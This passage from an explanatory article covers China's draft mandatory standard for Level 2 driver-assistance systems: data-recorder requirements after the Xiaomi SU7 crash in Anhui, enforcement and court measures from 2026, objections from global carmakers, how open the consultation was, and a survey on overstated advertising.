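The public learned what the car had done in the Anhui crash from a summary by Xiaomi. Under the draft, a navigation-assisted system may not activate unless its data recorder is working (4.8.1.2.2). The recorder must store data from before and after certain events, and the draft provides for locking records to prevent overwriting. The rules also cover how investigators read the data and whether the recorder survives a crash. According to the drafting notes, neither UN Regulation 79 nor Regulation 171 contains such rules for the car.

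Later measures make these records more useful. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an online guide, describes a one-year enforcement campaign that began in August 2026, in which four agencies check whether manufacturers have tested their driver assistance adequately, advertise it accurately and keep complete logs for investigators. In September the Supreme People's Court issued an opinion that lets courts order a manufacturer to hand over true and complete data when they need it to establish the cause of a crash. The opinion also provides remedies for buyers misled about a system's capabilities.

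A good data recorder would show the exact interval between the SU7's alert and the impact, and whether the system switched itself off. It might not show how far away the barriers were when the cameras could first have detected them. Investigators would need the camera images as well as the list of detected objects to determine that distance.

### Objections and replies

China's rules add work for carmakers that sell worldwide. *China mandates safety rules for driver-assist systems as adoption hits 70%* (Li, 2026) describes them as stricter than international regulations. SESEC, a European office that monitors Chinese standards, lists differences in driver monitoring, lockouts, test scenes, pass criteria and data recording. If the final text keeps the draft's ban on hands-free driving, a hands-free system approved under the UN rules would need changes before its manufacturer could sell it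 in China.

The ministry replies that it based the extra scenes on everyday Chinese roads and on crashes, and that Regulation 171's requirements are deliberately general to leave room for many kinds of system. It created three types of system because it accepts that products differ too much for one set of rules. This division makes the standard easier to apply, but it is also why basic systems get so few requirements about alerts.

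Outsiders can't easily judge how well the ministry answered other objections. In 2025 it received 1,764 comments from 64 organisations in the working group on driver assistance, yet it listed "none" under major disagreements. The public had one week in April 2026 to comment on a later draft, according to Internet Info Agency's *Draft Mandatory National Standard for Level 2 ADAS Released* (2026). Xiaomi, Tesla, BYD and an affiliate of Huawei were among the companies that helped write that draft. These companies know the technology best but have an interest in tests their cars can pass. Six companies supplied cars for trials in the summer of 2025, after which the drafters adjusted some of the scenes. The notes don't include the number of cars that would have passed the obstacle tests before those changes.

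Others doubt that drivers understand these systems. In a survey of more than 1,000 transport specialists in ten countries, two-thirds said that advertising overstates what driver assistance can do, according to The Business Times' *Misuse of driver-assistance systems biggest risk to road safety*. The Italian brake maker Brembo paid for the survey, which measured opinions rather than crashes. China's response is to combine compulsory training with limits on advertising. Drivers would still not learn which kinds of roadworks barrier the emergency braking system can recognise unless the manufacturer includes that in the instructions.
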